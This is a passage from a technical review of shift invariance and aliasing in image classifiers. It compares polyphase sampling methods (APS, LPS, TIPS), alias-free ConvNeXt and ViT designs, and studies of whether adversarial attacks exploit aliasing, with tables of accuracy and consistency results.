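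For the main tests, Chaman and Dokmanić trained networks without shifted images, then tested them with random circular shifts of up to 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and up to 32 on ImageNet. For a more ordinary test on CIFAR-10, they trained separate networks with zero padding, added a 3-pixel black border to each test image and took random 32-pixel crops. The table gives their results for ResNet-18.

| Downsampling | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 consistency, circular | CIFAR-10 consistency, crops | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet consistency, circular |
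|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stride | 91.96% | 90.88% | 90.81% | 64.88% | 80.39% |
| 5×5 blur | 94.28% | 98.19% | 95.13% | 66.85% | 87.88% |
| APS | 93.97% | 100% | 95.12% | 67.05% | 100% |
| APS with 5×5 blur | 94.48% | 100% | 96.25% | 67.52% | 99.98% |

(The CIFAR-10 accuracies are for the networks in the circular test.)

APS was no steadier than the strong blur on crops, though combining the two was steadier than using either alone. A crop changes the values at the border, and each convolution spreads the difference further inwards. The new values also change the norms, so APS may choose a different grid.

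The gain in accuracy from APS depends on how the networks are trained. When the CIFAR-10 training images included random shifts, an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 94.33% accuracy, and one with APS and a 3×3 blur reached 94.61%. With ResNet-50, the ordinary network was more accurate, at 94.77% compared with 94.39%. The networks with APS were still more consistent under circular shifts.

APS also avoids the dependence on typical images that Azulay and Weiss found in blurred networks, at least for circular shifts. On upside-down CIFAR-10 images, consistency fell to 89.21% for the network with a 5×5 blur and to 84.94% for an ordinary network trained on shifted images, but stayed at 100% for APS. Accuracy on these images was below 50% for every method, so APS's answers were mostly wrong even though they did not change with the shift.

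The extra computation is moderate. A forward pass of ResNet-18 on a 224-pixel image took 11.9 milliseconds with APS, compared with 8.2 without it.

### Ties, noise and fractional shifts

If two grids have equal norms, APS can't choose between them based on content. The earlier row of alternating +1 and −1 is an exact tie, so a fixed tie-breaking rule would give the same result as plain stride 2. Ties were rare in photographs. Of the 50,000 ImageNet test images, they affected 2 with a 3×3 blur and 10 with a 5×5 blur, which accounts for the missing 0.02% in the table. There were none without a blur, perhaps because blurring makes the grids more alike. Chaman and Dokmanić suggest comparing the sum of two different norms, which is less likely to tie.

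Near-ties could matter more. If two norms are 5.00 and 4.99, slight noise can reverse their order, and the layer then outputs a different set of values, much as an ordinary layer does after a shift. Chaman and Dokmanić did not test this. APS remained fully consistent when they erased small patches from test images, but they compared shifted copies of the same damaged image rather than the damaged image with the intact one. A blur should limit the harm from a reversed choice, since it makes the values on the grids similar.

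The exactness argument also fails for fractional shifts. When an image moves by half a pixel, each new value mixes neighbouring old values, and no grid holds the original ones. So aliasing matters again, even for a layer that chooses its grid well.

Whole-pixel shifts cause a related difficulty for tasks that need positions. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, point out that shifting the input by one pixel should move a half-size map by half a pixel, which the map's grid cannot represent. They therefore count a layer as equivariant if the map either stays still or moves by one grid position.

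### Learning which grid to keep

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues wanted a selection rule that helps with the task as well as giving invariance. Their learnable polyphase sampling (LPS) replaces the norm with a score from a small convolutional network. The same network scores every grid and averages its output over all positions, so when a shift swaps the grids, the scores swap too and the exactness argument still holds. At test time the layer keeps the grid with the highest score. During training it uses a weighted mixture of the grids, because choosing a single grid provides no useful gradient. The weights gradually concentrate on one grid as training proceeds.

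On ImageNet with circular shifts, APS and LPS both made ResNet-18 fully consistent, and LPS was slightly more accurate (67.39% against 67.05%). With a 2×2 blur, the accuracy gap widened (68.45% against 67.60%). Rojas-Gomez and colleagues also ran Zhang's test with ordinary crops. Adding LPS to a ResNet-50 with the [1, 2, 1] blur raised consistency from 90.91% to 91.43% and accuracy from 76.83% to 77.14%. For ResNet-101 with the same blur, consistency rose by only about 0.1 points.

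The rule LPS learned is very different from APS. In a ResNet-101, LPS chose the grid with the largest norm, which APS would pick, 20.57% of the time, while random choice among the four grids would pick it 25% of the time. Replacing LPS with APS in the trained network cut accuracy from 78.8% to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. The researchers found no pattern that explained LPS's choices.

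A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so it must enlarge the feature maps it has downsampled. LPS records which grid it kept when downsampling and puts the values back on that grid when upsampling. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, this raised consistency under circular shifts from 96.23% to 100%. Chaman and Dokmanić's *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) had already extended APS in the same way for networks that reconstruct MRI and CT scans.

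### Mixing the grids

Saha and Gokhale's translation invariant polyphase sampling (TIPS) adds the four grids together with learned weights, which a small network computes from the whole feature map. An extra loss term trains this network to undo random shifts of the map. Across 576 models, Saha and Gokhale found that those whose pooling layers more often output the largest value in the window were less stable under shifts. TIPS is meant to weaken this tendency to pick the largest value.

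Another term is supposed to discourage both equal weights and weights concentrated on one grid. But as printed, its two parts combine into (1 − s²) times the norm of the weights, where s is the stride. Training lowers this term by concentrating the weights, so the formula discourages only equal weights.

The exactness argument also does not carry over. The small network is shift-invariant, so a one-pixel circular shift swaps the grids but leaves the weights unchanged. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the example row would total 6.1 before the shift and 4.9 after it. Saha and Gokhale report 100% consistency under circular shifts in all their classification tests, but this does not follow from the layer as they describe it.

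Their results for ordinary shifts are more informative. They moved each image by up to an eighth of its width and height and left the gap blank. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

| Downsampling | Accuracy | Consistency | Accuracy with 5×5 blur | Consistency with 5×5 blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 64.88% | 82.41% | 66.85% | 87.43% |
| APS | 67.05% | 86.39% | 67.52% | 87.02% |
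| LPS | 67.39% | 86.17% | 69.11% | 86.58% |
| TIPS | 69.02% | 87.42% | 70.01% | 87.51% |

Blurring alone gave more consistent predictions than APS or LPS, even when those also had a blur, and was about as consistent as TIPS. With the deeper ResNet-101, choosing or mixing grids raised consistency from 90.70% with a blur alone to 91.23% with APS added, 92.49% with LPS and 93.11% with TIPS. Several of the comparison accuracies in the ResNet-18 table match earlier papers to the second decimal, so they may not come from new training runs.

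Saha and Gokhale say that TIPS cannot be applied directly to vision transformers, in which three components break invariance: the strided patches, the position labels added to them and, in some designs, attention restricted to fixed windows. The transformer ViT-B/16 was more accurate on ImageNet than the ResNet-101 with max pooling but, despite training on a larger dataset, was less consistent under ordinary shifts (84.38% against 89.05%).

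The idea behind APS can still apply to the patches. With 16-pixel patches there are 256 patch grids, and a content-based rule could choose among them. *Making vision transformers truly shift-equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea. Saha and Gokhale cite it among the evidence that polyphase methods help with circular shifts but struggle with ordinary ones.

### Centring on the largest value

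*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, from March 2026, uses the content to choose an origin. The layer finds the largest value in the map and centres a set of Gaussian-Hermite functions on it. These are bell curves multiplied by polynomials, and they oscillate faster as their order rises. The layer measures how strongly each function is present in the map, then rebuilds a smaller map from the lower orders. Because the origin moves with the image, a circular shift by whole pixels leaves the output unchanged, including its position, whereas the output of APS can move by one place.

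The bell-shaped weighting also acts as a low-pass filter. The paper says this reduces aliasing but does not measure by how much. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 95.54% accuracy with ResNet-18, compared with 94.48% for APS. With ResNet-20, ResNet-50 and ResNet-56, the two methods differed by at most about 0.3 points, and the new method was slightly worse than APS on ResNet-20. On CIFAR-100, it reached 77.92% with ResNet-18, compared with 77.12% for APS. All these networks were fully consistent under circular shifts.

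The comparison on CIFAR-10 is not entirely clear, because the paper describes a 3-tap blur and ten training runs for every method, but its accuracies for APS are identical to those Chaman and Dokmanić had published for a 5×5 blur. The paper reports no results for ImageNet or ordinary crops. Its pooling took 2.71 milliseconds, about the same as APS but ten times as long as max pooling. The origin also depends on a single value, so noise seems more likely to move it than to reverse a comparison of norms over whole grids.

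### Tests against attacks

The papers on APS and Gaussian-Hermite sampling report no adversarial attacks, and the main experiments on LPS include none. Saha and Gokhale attacked ResNet-34 networks with FGSM and PGD under L2 and L-infinity limits. They report that TIPS resisted the attacks better than earlier pooling methods, and that steadier networks were generally more robust. They show these results only as curves and did not test with AutoAttack. A second experiment, which they call a patch attack, erases squares at random, so it involves no adversary.

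Standard gradient attacks may also be a poor test of layers that make a discrete choice. The gradient passes through the values that APS keeps but doesn't directly indicate how to make APS choose another grid. An attacker could change the whole map with a small perturbation that reverses the order of two close norms, and an ordinary PGD test might miss this.

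## Networks built to avoid aliasing throughout

A blur before each stride guarantees a steady final average only if the later layers are linear, and the activation functions between layers, such as ReLU, are not. The table works through the earlier example from Azulay and Weiss to its final sums. The bias of −5 subtracts 5 from each value before the ReLU is applied.

| Step | 1 in the fourth place | 1 in the third place |
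|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Blur with 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 |
| Stride 2 | 0, 4, 4, 0 (sum 8) | 1, 6, 1, 0 (sum 8) |
| ReLU with bias −5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 (sum 0) | 0, 1, 0, 0 (sum 1) |

Azulay and Weiss print the last sum as 6, but a ReLU gives 6 − 5 = 1. A hard threshold that passes any value above 5 unchanged would give 6. The error doesn't affect their argument, because the two sums differ either way.

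Like Chaman and Dokmanić's cosine, a second example from Azulay and Weiss shows that even an ideal low-pass filter doesn't solve the problem. After stride 2, one position gives a single 1 among zeros, while the other gives two central values of about 0.64 with smaller positive and negative values around them. Both rows again sum to 1. Subtracting 0.8 and applying a ReLU then leaves 0.2 in the first row and only zeros in the second.

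### How activations create new frequencies

Multiplying two waves produces waves at the sum and the difference of their frequencies. Squaring a wave therefore doubles its frequency, and a polynomial of degree n multiplies the highest frequency in a feature map by at most n. The new frequencies may be too high for the map's grid to represent, so an activation can cause aliasing even when the resolution stays the same.

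Squaring a cosine with three cycles across eight pixels gives a wave with six cycles, but eight pixels can represent at most four. The squared values repeat 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, which looks like a wave with two cycles. If the cosine moves by half a pixel, the squared values become 0.15, 0.15, 0.85, 0.85. A real two-cycle wave moved by half a pixel would read 0.85, 0.85, 0.15, 0.15, so the false wave has crests where it should have troughs.

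ReLU has no such limit, because it puts a sharp corner in a smooth wave, and a corner contains infinitely many frequencies. For a cosine of amplitude 1, ReLU outputs a constant, half of the original wave, and new waves at two, four, six and every higher even multiple of its frequency. The first three new waves have amplitudes of about 0.21, 0.04 and 0.02, and the amplitudes keep shrinking but never reach zero.

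### Applying the activation on a finer grid

The usual remedy comes from image generation. In *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) studied StyleGAN2, a network that generates pictures of faces and animals by enlarging a coarse map step by step. When the generated head moved, details such as hair and fur tended to stay at the same pixel positions. They traced this to several sources of information about absolute position, including image borders and aliasing. The aliasing came from imperfect enlargement filters and from the activations, and they found that the trained network amplified even faint traces of it.

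Karras and colleagues treat a feature map as a set of samples from a continuous function, and each layer as an operation on that function. Applied to the continuous function, a ReLU commutes with every shift, because it treats all points alike. The difficulty is only that the result contains frequencies too high for the grid. A computer can approximate the continuous operation in four steps:

1. Enlarge the map, using a filter that adds no new frequencies.
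2. Apply the activation on the finer grid.
3. Remove the frequencies that the original grid cannot represent.
4. Return to the original resolution.

Doubling the resolution fixes the example with the ideal filter. On the finer grid, both rows have the same values again, one place apart. The ReLU leaves 0.2 at the peak in both, and the filtered, subsampled rows have equal totals. But a smaller shift can put the peak between two points of the finer grid, where the nearest values are only 0.90. A ReLU that subtracts 0.95 would then respond when the peak is on a grid point but not when it is between two. The problem therefore still occurs on a finer grid, but with smaller shifts and weaker waves.

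The remaining aliasing can be small in practice. When a wave is near the grid's limit, ReLU creates a component at twice the wave's frequency, which aliases at the original resolution with an amplitude of 0.21. At double resolution, the first component that folds back into the range the filter keeps is at four times the wave's frequency, and its amplitude is only 0.04. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba prove a related bound for activations that are close to a low-degree polynomial. If the enlargement is sufficient for that polynomial, the aliasing error is at most twice the approximation error. They still considered this insufficient against an adversary and also modified the ReLU itself.

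Karras and colleagues measured, in decibels, how closely the image produced by shifting the generator's input matched a shifted copy of its original output. Each 10-decibel increase means a tenth of the squared error. The score was 40.0 without upsampling around the activations and 66.7 when the resolution was doubled there. Quadrupling the resolution raised the score to 74.2 but took 2.3 times as long as doubling. Image quality changed little.

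The filters also had to be very strong. When Karras and colleagues redesigned StyleGAN2, adding the finer grid raised the score from 24.6 to only 30.6, and then setting the filters' cutoff safely below the grid's limit raised it to 43.9. A generator can tolerate such strong filtering in its early layers because their resolution is somewhat arbitrary, but a classifier may lose detail that it needs.

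### Alias-Free Convnets

Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) wanted a classifier with no aliasing, so in *Alias-Free Convnets* they replaced ConvNeXt's activation, a smooth relative of ReLU called GELU, with a polynomial. The polynomial, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², has separate coefficients for each channel. These start at values that make the curve resemble GELU, and training then adjusts them.

Enlarging the map by a factor of (d + 1)/2 before applying a polynomial of degree d is enough to let the next filter remove all the aliases. Let F be the highest frequency that the original grid can represent. The polynomial's output contains frequencies up to dF, and the finer grid can represent frequencies up to (d + 1)F/2. A frequency f above that limit folds to (d + 1)F − f. The highest frequency, dF, folds to F, so no alias falls below F, and the next filter removes them all. For squaring, a factor of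 1.5 is enough. In the example with three cycles, the filter then removes the six-cycle wave and leaves ½ everywhere, whatever the shift.

The filters before subsampling are ideal too. The network takes the Fourier transform of each feature map, sets every frequency at or above the new limit to zero and applies the inverse transform. Convolutions wrap around at the edges, so each map behaves like one period of a repeating pattern.

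Two other parts of ConvNeXt needed changes, including its normalisation, which divides the values at each pixel by their standard deviation across the channels. Since the divisor differs from pixel to pixel, this is equivalent to multiplying one map by another, which creates new frequencies. Michaeli and colleagues instead divide the whole layer by a single standard deviation.

The network's first layer is a convolution with stride 4 and no activation before it, so a low-pass filter there would have the same effect as shrinking the photograph to a quarter of its width and height. The design therefore adds an activation before the filter, which gives the network a chance to turn fine texture into broader responses that survive filtering. Enlarging full-size maps would take too much computation, so this activation multiplies the map by a copy of itself that contains only the lowest three-quarters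 of the frequencies. The product contains frequencies up to 1.75 times the grid's limit. Those above the limit alias to frequencies no lower than a quarter of the limit, which is where the filter for stride 4 begins to cut.

### What the proof covers

The proof needs a definition of a shift by part of a pixel. Let x be a row of samples with spacing T. By the sampling theorem, exactly one function z(t) has those samples and no frequencies above the grid's limit. Shifting x by Δ means sampling z at the points nT + Δ, where Δ need not be a multiple of T. A layer f is equivariant in this sense if

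f(shift(x)) = shift(f(x)) for every real Δ

A one-pixel shift of the image should move a half-size map by half a grid step, a problem that came up with polyphase sampling. This definition also gives that half-step shift a meaning, because the values of a map without aliasing determine what the shifted map looks like.

Michaeli and colleagues prove that the polynomial activation, with its enlargement and filter, meets the definition. Convolutions and ideally filtered strides also meet it, and so does any chain of these layers. Shifting the image therefore only shifts the continuous function that the last map before the classifier represents. The map's average equals that function's mean, which doesn't depend on position, so the predicted label cannot change. Like the guarantee for APS, this one holds for any weights and any image, but it also covers fractional shifts. It requires that the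 image wraps around and that fractional shifts use ideal interpolation.

In a numerical check, 64 images were shifted by half a pixel and the feature maps were compared at every layer. The differences were negligible in the alias-free network. In the ordinary network and in one with adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), the normalised difference was at least 50% at every layer.

### Accuracy, consistency and searched-for shifts

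The table shows how ImageNet accuracy and consistency under random circular shifts changed as Michaeli and colleagues added modifications one at a time.

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt with wrapped edges | 82.12% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| + polynomial activation | 81.77% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| + ideal filter before strides | 78.99% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
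| + activation before the first stride | 81.51% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| + normalisation by layer | 80.66% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| + finer grid for activations | 81.04% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt with APS | 82.11% | 99.998% | 93.2% |

With ideal filters before every stride, a half-pixel shift still changed the network's prediction for about 3% of images. Applying the activations on a finer grid removed all of these changes, which is good evidence that aliasing from activations matters in a trained classifier. This aliasing may also explain some of the errors that remained in blur-pooled networks, although those networks had weaker filters and a different activation.

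The final network is 1.08 points less accurate than the original. Michaeli and colleagues attribute this mainly to the new normalisation, which lowered accuracy by 0.85 points, the largest drop that later steps did not mostly recover. They suggest that the old normalisation, by dividing each pixel separately, acted as an extra nonlinearity that gave the network more capacity. The step that achieved exact invariance raised accuracy by 0.38 points, so requiring invariance does not seem to have caused the loss.

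They also searched for the worst shift of each image, counting an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every circular shift in a set. One set contained whole-pixel shifts of up to 31 pixels in each direction, another half-pixel steps over the same range, and the last finer fractions of a single pixel.

| Network | No shift | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst half-pixel step | Worst fraction of one pixel |
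|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt with wrapped edges | 82.12% | 76.63% | 73.65% | 77.82% |
| With APS | 82.11% | 82.11% | 79.68% | 76.31% |
| Alias-free | 81.04% | 81.04% | 81.04% | 81.04% |

Testing with half-pixel shifts understates the weakness of APS. APS gives the same answer for shifts that differ by whole pixels, so thousands of half-pixel shifts amount to only four distinct tests. With shifts by finer fractions of a pixel, APS did worse than the ordinary network.

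A larger search over circular shifts could not lower the alias-free network's score. That guarantee doesn't extend to adversarial examples, which change pixel values in other ways, and Michaeli and colleagues did not test FGSM or PGD attacks.

Guaranteed invariance to shifts helped more on unusual images. On ImageNet-C, the collection of corrupted photographs, fractional shifts found by search reduced the other networks' accuracy by about 5% of its value when the corruption was mild and by as much as 23% when it was severe. The alias-free network lost no accuracy. This agrees with Azulay and Weiss's finding that the invariance a network learns in training applies mainly to images like those it has seen.

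### Patches and attention

Vision transformers raise two further difficulties. The first is the large stride they use when turning image patches into tokens, which are lists of numbers. With 16-pixel patches, the textbook fix would be to filter out any detail too fine for the patch grid. In a 224-pixel image, that grid is 14 by 14 and can represent at most seven cycles in each direction, so the filter would leave little but broad shading.

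*Alias-Free ViT* (Hagay Michaeli and Daniel Soudry, October 2025) avoids this by building on XCiT, which produces its tokens through a short series of small-stride convolutions. Each stride has its own, milder filter, and the network applies activations between strides, on a finer grid. It can therefore respond to fine detail before a later filter removes it.

The other difficulty is attention, the operation by which transformers combine information from different tokens. Each token has a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of the matrices Q, K and V. Apart from a scaling factor, standard attention computes softmax(QKᵀ)V. QKᵀ compares every token with every other, and softmax turns each of its rows into positive weights that add up to 1. If the tokens move by exactly one position, the weights move with them. A smaller shift changes the tokens' values, so the exponential inside softmax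 acts on different numbers. *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), which deals with image generation, also lists self-attention among the operations that are not shift-equivariant.

Linear attention changes the order of multiplication to Q(KᵀV), where KᵀV compares channels instead of tokens. Each entry of KᵀV is the sum, over all positions, of one channel of K times one channel of V. When the image shifts, both channels shift together, and the sum stays the same. In the Fourier transform, the shift multiplies both channels by the same phase factor, which cancels in the product.

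For example, suppose a key channel and a value channel both contain 1, 0, −1, 0. Multiplied position by position, their values give products that add up to 2. After a half-pixel shift, both channels contain 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, and the products still add up to 2. Standard attention instead uses products between single positions, and the largest of these falls from 1 to 0.5.

Because KᵀV doesn't depend on the shift, a network can apply any function to it, including softmax, without creating aliasing. Multiplying Q by the result only mixes channels, in the same proportions at every position, so the output moves with the image. XCiT's own attention, which applies softmax to a comparison of the channels of K and Q, has the same property, so *Alias-Free ViT* could keep it unchanged.

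The paper also removes the position labels, which tie each token to a fixed place. In a separate test on the smallest XCiT, removing them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 70.7%, perhaps because the convolutions already provide enough information about position.

*Alias-Free ViT* keeps GELU on a finer grid rather than adopting the polynomial activations, and so gives up the exact guarantee. In the smallest network, polynomials reduced accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%, with most of the loss coming from the layers that create the tokens. *UNet-AF* (2026), a later alias-free design, also uses a smooth activation that grows linearly, because a polynomial can amplify small numerical errors in equivariance.

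The table gives ImageNet results for two sizes of XCiT. The worst-shift columns cover circular shifts of up to six pixels in whole-pixel steps and up to three pixels in half-pixel steps.

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel | Consistency, half-pixel | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst half-pixel step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| XCiT-Nano with APS | 68.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
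| XCiT-Nano, alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| XCiT-Small with APS | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

The alias-free versions kept almost all of their accuracy under the worst shift, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Giving up the guarantee for the sake of accuracy seems sensible here, since fewer than 1.5% of random shifts changed the predicted class.

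### Borders, computing time and accuracy

All these figures are for circular shifts. When a camera moves, the picture's content changes at its edges, so no design can guarantee the same answer. Karras and colleagues reduced the influence of borders by computing each feature map with a 10-pixel margin beyond the visible picture, but a classifier has no image data outside the frame.

Alias-free networks were also more stable in tests with ordinary crops, but by a smaller margin. When Michaeli and colleagues let an adversary move the crop by up to 10 pixels, the alias-free ConvNeXt was 2.9 points more accurate than the ordinary network with wrapped edges and 2 points more accurate than APS. It was the best network they tested when shifts of two pixels or more were allowed. In another test, they placed the image on a black border and moved it by fractions of a pixel with bilinear interpolation,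 and the advantage exceeded four points at the finest steps.

*Alias-Free ViT* reports similar tests with crops that moved by up to six pixels and bilinear shifts of up to one pixel. Its model outperformed XCiT, with and without APS, and three other transformers (CvT, Swin and the much larger ViT-Base). ViT-Base lost the most accuracy when the crop moved, but it did better than ordinary XCiT, CvT and Swin under bilinear shifts.

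The proof also assumes that the image was sampled correctly from a scene without excessively fine detail. Michaeli and colleagues argue that camera optics largely ensure this, but acknowledge that a camera's later processing is nonlinear and may undo it. Resizing with a narrow kernel would also break the assumption, because the image would already contain aliasing when it reached the network.

The most obvious obstacle is computing time. On the same eight graphics processors, the alias-free ConvNeXt took 418 hours to train, compared with 84 for the original and 93 with APS. It took 9.16 milliseconds to classify an image, compared with 1.39 for the original. The alias-free XCiT-Small took 487 hours to train instead of 69. Most of the extra time goes into enlarging and shrinking maps with Fourier transforms, for which graphics processors are not well optimised. Some of this time may be avoidable.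 Karras and colleagues wrote code that combined the enlargement, activation and shrinking, which made training ten times faster, and one version of their generator needed 42% more processor time than StyleGAN2. However, they used short filters rather than full Fourier transforms, so a classifier with ideal filters might not gain as much.

*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) presents a method that needs no retraining. It runs an existing transformer once at each of K patch-grid offsets, then realigns and averages the outputs. Averaging reduces the influence of any one grid but does not remove the aliasing within each pass.

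Accuracy results on smaller datasets are mixed. After pretraining on ImageNet, the alias-free XCiT-Small was 0.2 to 0.4 points more accurate than the original on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs. When *Alias-Free ViT* trained the networks from scratch on these datasets, the alias-free versions of both sizes were 0.7 to 1.9 points less accurate than the originals. This is surprising because networks with built-in shift invariance don't have to learn it from examples, so they might be expected to do especially well with little training data.

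## Whether adversarial attacks work through aliasing

In the toy edge filter, a stride turned a faint, fine pattern into a strong false signal. Trained networks contain strides too, so attacks on them might work in the same way. Researchers have looked for evidence by counting aliased frequencies while a network is under attack, by comparing aliasing in networks that do and don't resist attacks, and by removing much of the aliasing before attacking. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba conclude that aliasing helps drive adversarial attacks, but Ribeiro and Schön doubt that it is the main weakness.

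### Counting aliased frequencies under attack

In their study of the 34-layer ResNet, Ribeiro and Schön sorted every entry in the spectrum of a subsampled map into four classes. At stride 2, four frequencies fold into each entry, and the entry's class depends on which of them exceed a threshold of one tenth of the largest entry in that spectrum. The table illustrates the classes with invented amplitudes and a threshold of 10. It uses a single row, where only two frequencies fold together.

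| Class | Frequency that belongs there | Frequency that folds in |
|---|---|---|
| No pass | 4 | 3 |
| Non-aliased | 40 | 3 |
| Aliased | 4 | 30 |
| Aliased-tangled | 40 | 30 |

A later layer could correct for an aliased entry fairly easily, because the entry still holds a single wave, though at the wrong frequency. A tangled entry holds a sum of waves, which a later layer would have to separate.

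The printed rule takes the first block of the original spectrum as the correct source for every entry. This seems to be a mistake, because the first block is correct only for the lower half of the subsampled spectrum in each direction. For example, stride 2 preserves a cosine with one cycle every eight pixels, but the rule would label one of its two entries aliased. The tangled class doesn't depend on which block is correct, and most of the entries that Ribeiro and Schön counted as aliased were tangled. Their estimate that about half of all entries are aliased is therefore probably roughly right, even if their code follows the printed rule.

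The aliased share was highest in the deeper layers, while early layers had more entries too weak to matter. The share was nearly the same for photographs the network classified correctly and those it got wrong, so aliasing on ordinary photographs seems to have little to do with whether the answer is right. Ribeiro and Schön then attacked the network with 100-step PGD under increasing L-infinity limits. The share of aliased entries rose only slightly, so they doubt that the attack mainly exploits aliasing.

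But a count of entries is a coarse measure. The ResNet's first subsampled map has 112 by 112 positions, so its spectrum has 12,544 entries, and a single striped pattern changes only one or two of them. An attack could also change the strength or phase of entries that were already aliased without changing the count. If a new false wave became the largest entry in a map, it would raise the threshold and remove weaker entries from the count. The small rise is good evidence that PGD doesn't add many new aliased frequencies to the maps, but much weaker evidence against an attack that uses a few of them.

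### How redundant channels can undo aliasing

Ribeiro and Schön hypothesise that redundant channels help networks work around aliasing. For example, suppose one channel copies each pixel and another copies its right-hand neighbour. After stride 2, the first channel holds the even pixels and the second holds the odd ones. The striped row of +1 and −1 becomes +1, +1, +1, +1 in one channel and −1, −1, −1, −1 in the other. Either channel alone looks like uniform shading, but together they contain the whole row. A later layer can detect the stripes by subtracting one channel from the other.

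For an image, this takes four output channels for every input channel, because stride 2 keeps one position in four. The first convolution in a standard ResNet has more than enough output channels. It turns three colour channels of 224 by 224 values into 64 channels of 112 by 112, more than five times as many values. Later reductions usually double the number of channels while keeping a quarter of the positions, so the number of values halves and some information must be lost.

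Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing in Convnets*, give this idea an exact form for layers that process rows rather than images. Their tools come from frame theory, the study of redundant ways to represent a signal. They treat a strided layer, without its activation, as one linear operation Θ that turns a row x into the outputs of all M filters, and they look for two numbers A and B such that, for every row,

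A‖x‖² ≤ ‖Θx‖² ≤ B‖x‖²

Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared values, often called the energy. If A is greater than zero, different rows always give different outputs, so the layer loses no information. B limits how much a small change can grow, because a change v in the input of a linear layer changes the output by exactly Θv.

Both numbers can be estimated from the filters' frequency responses. For a stride of d and a row of L values, Haider and colleagues define

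G_n[k] = (1/d) × the sum over all filters j of ŵ_j[k] × conj(ŵ_j[k − nL/d])

where ŵ_j[k] is the response of filter j at frequency k, and "conj" is the complex conjugate, which reverses the phase. The stride folds the frequencies k and k − nL/d together. G_0 adds up the squared strength of the filters at each frequency. The others, from n = 1 to d − 1, are the aliasing terms, and they are large when the filters pass two colliding frequencies in a consistent phase relation. The estimates are then

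A = the smallest value, over all k, of G_0[k] − |G_1[k]| − … − |G_{d−1}[k]|

B = the largest value, over all k, of G_0[k] + |G_1[k]| + … + |G_{d−1}[k]|

Smaller aliasing terms bring A and B closer together. The layer scales the energy of every row by the same factor if and only if G_0 is constant and all the aliasing terms are zero.

In the two-channel example, the copying filter contributes +½ to G_1 at every frequency and the filter that copies the neighbour contributes −½, so G_1 is zero. G_0 is 1, and A and B both equal 1. The layer neither loses nor amplifies anything, although every channel is completely aliased. A count or measure taken one channel at a time, like Ribeiro and Schön's, would show heavy aliasing in this harmless layer.

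Such cancellation may be common at the start of training. Haider and colleagues prove that for random filters with suitably scaled weights and a length that is a multiple of the stride, the aliasing terms are zero on average, with a variance between 1/M and 2/M. With 256 channels, a typical aliasing term is less than a tenth of the average G_0. They also propose penalties that would push the terms towards zero during training, and which were up to 32 times faster to compute than the usual penalty. They left trials in larger networks to later work and ran no attacks.

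Their bounds account for the size of a change but not its frequency. In the toy edge filter, the striped pattern has four times its original energy after filtering at stride 1, but only twice at stride 2, because stride 2 discards half the values. Stride 2 makes the change smaller overall but more misleading, because it turns the stripes into uniform shading.

A layer with stride 1 has no aliasing terms, but it can still amplify a small change as much as its filters allow. Even a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, has this weakness. FGSM can change its score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the score changes by 0.96 if the weights are ±0.01 and ε is 8/255, although no value changes by more than about 3% of its range. Adversarial examples therefore don't require aliasing, but it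 is still an open question whether aliasing makes them easier to find in convolutional networks.

### Less aliasing in adversarially trained networks

Another approach is to compare networks rather than images. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Aliasing coincides with CNNs vulnerability towards adversarial attacks*, reported that aliasing and vulnerability occur together. They extended this work in a journal article, *Aliasing and adversarial robust generalization of CNNs* (2022).

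Their measure compares what a strided convolution produces with what it would produce without aliasing. They first run the convolution at stride 1 and take the Fourier transform of the result. Deleting every frequency above the new Nyquist limit gives the alias-free spectrum, F_free. They then run the convolution with its normal stride to get the actual spectrum, F_strided. The aliasing measure AM adds up the absolute differences over all frequencies and averages the sums over K feature maps:

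AM = (1/K) × the sum over all maps k of ‖F_free,k − F_strided,k‖₁

By the folding formula, the difference at each frequency is the sum of the components that the stride folds into it from other frequencies. In an image at stride 2, there are three such components. AM therefore measures the strength of aliasing, whereas Ribeiro and Schön's measure is a count. In a one-dimensional version of AM, the striped row of +1 and −1 scores 1, and a uniform row scores 0.

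Stripes of +2 and −2 score 2, however, because the formula doesn't divide by the overall strength of the map. A network with larger values in its feature maps scores higher even if the next layer scales them down, so comparisons between separately trained networks are less certain than they look. Grabinski and colleagues note that the result also depends on the images, since smooth images produce less aliasing than textured ones.

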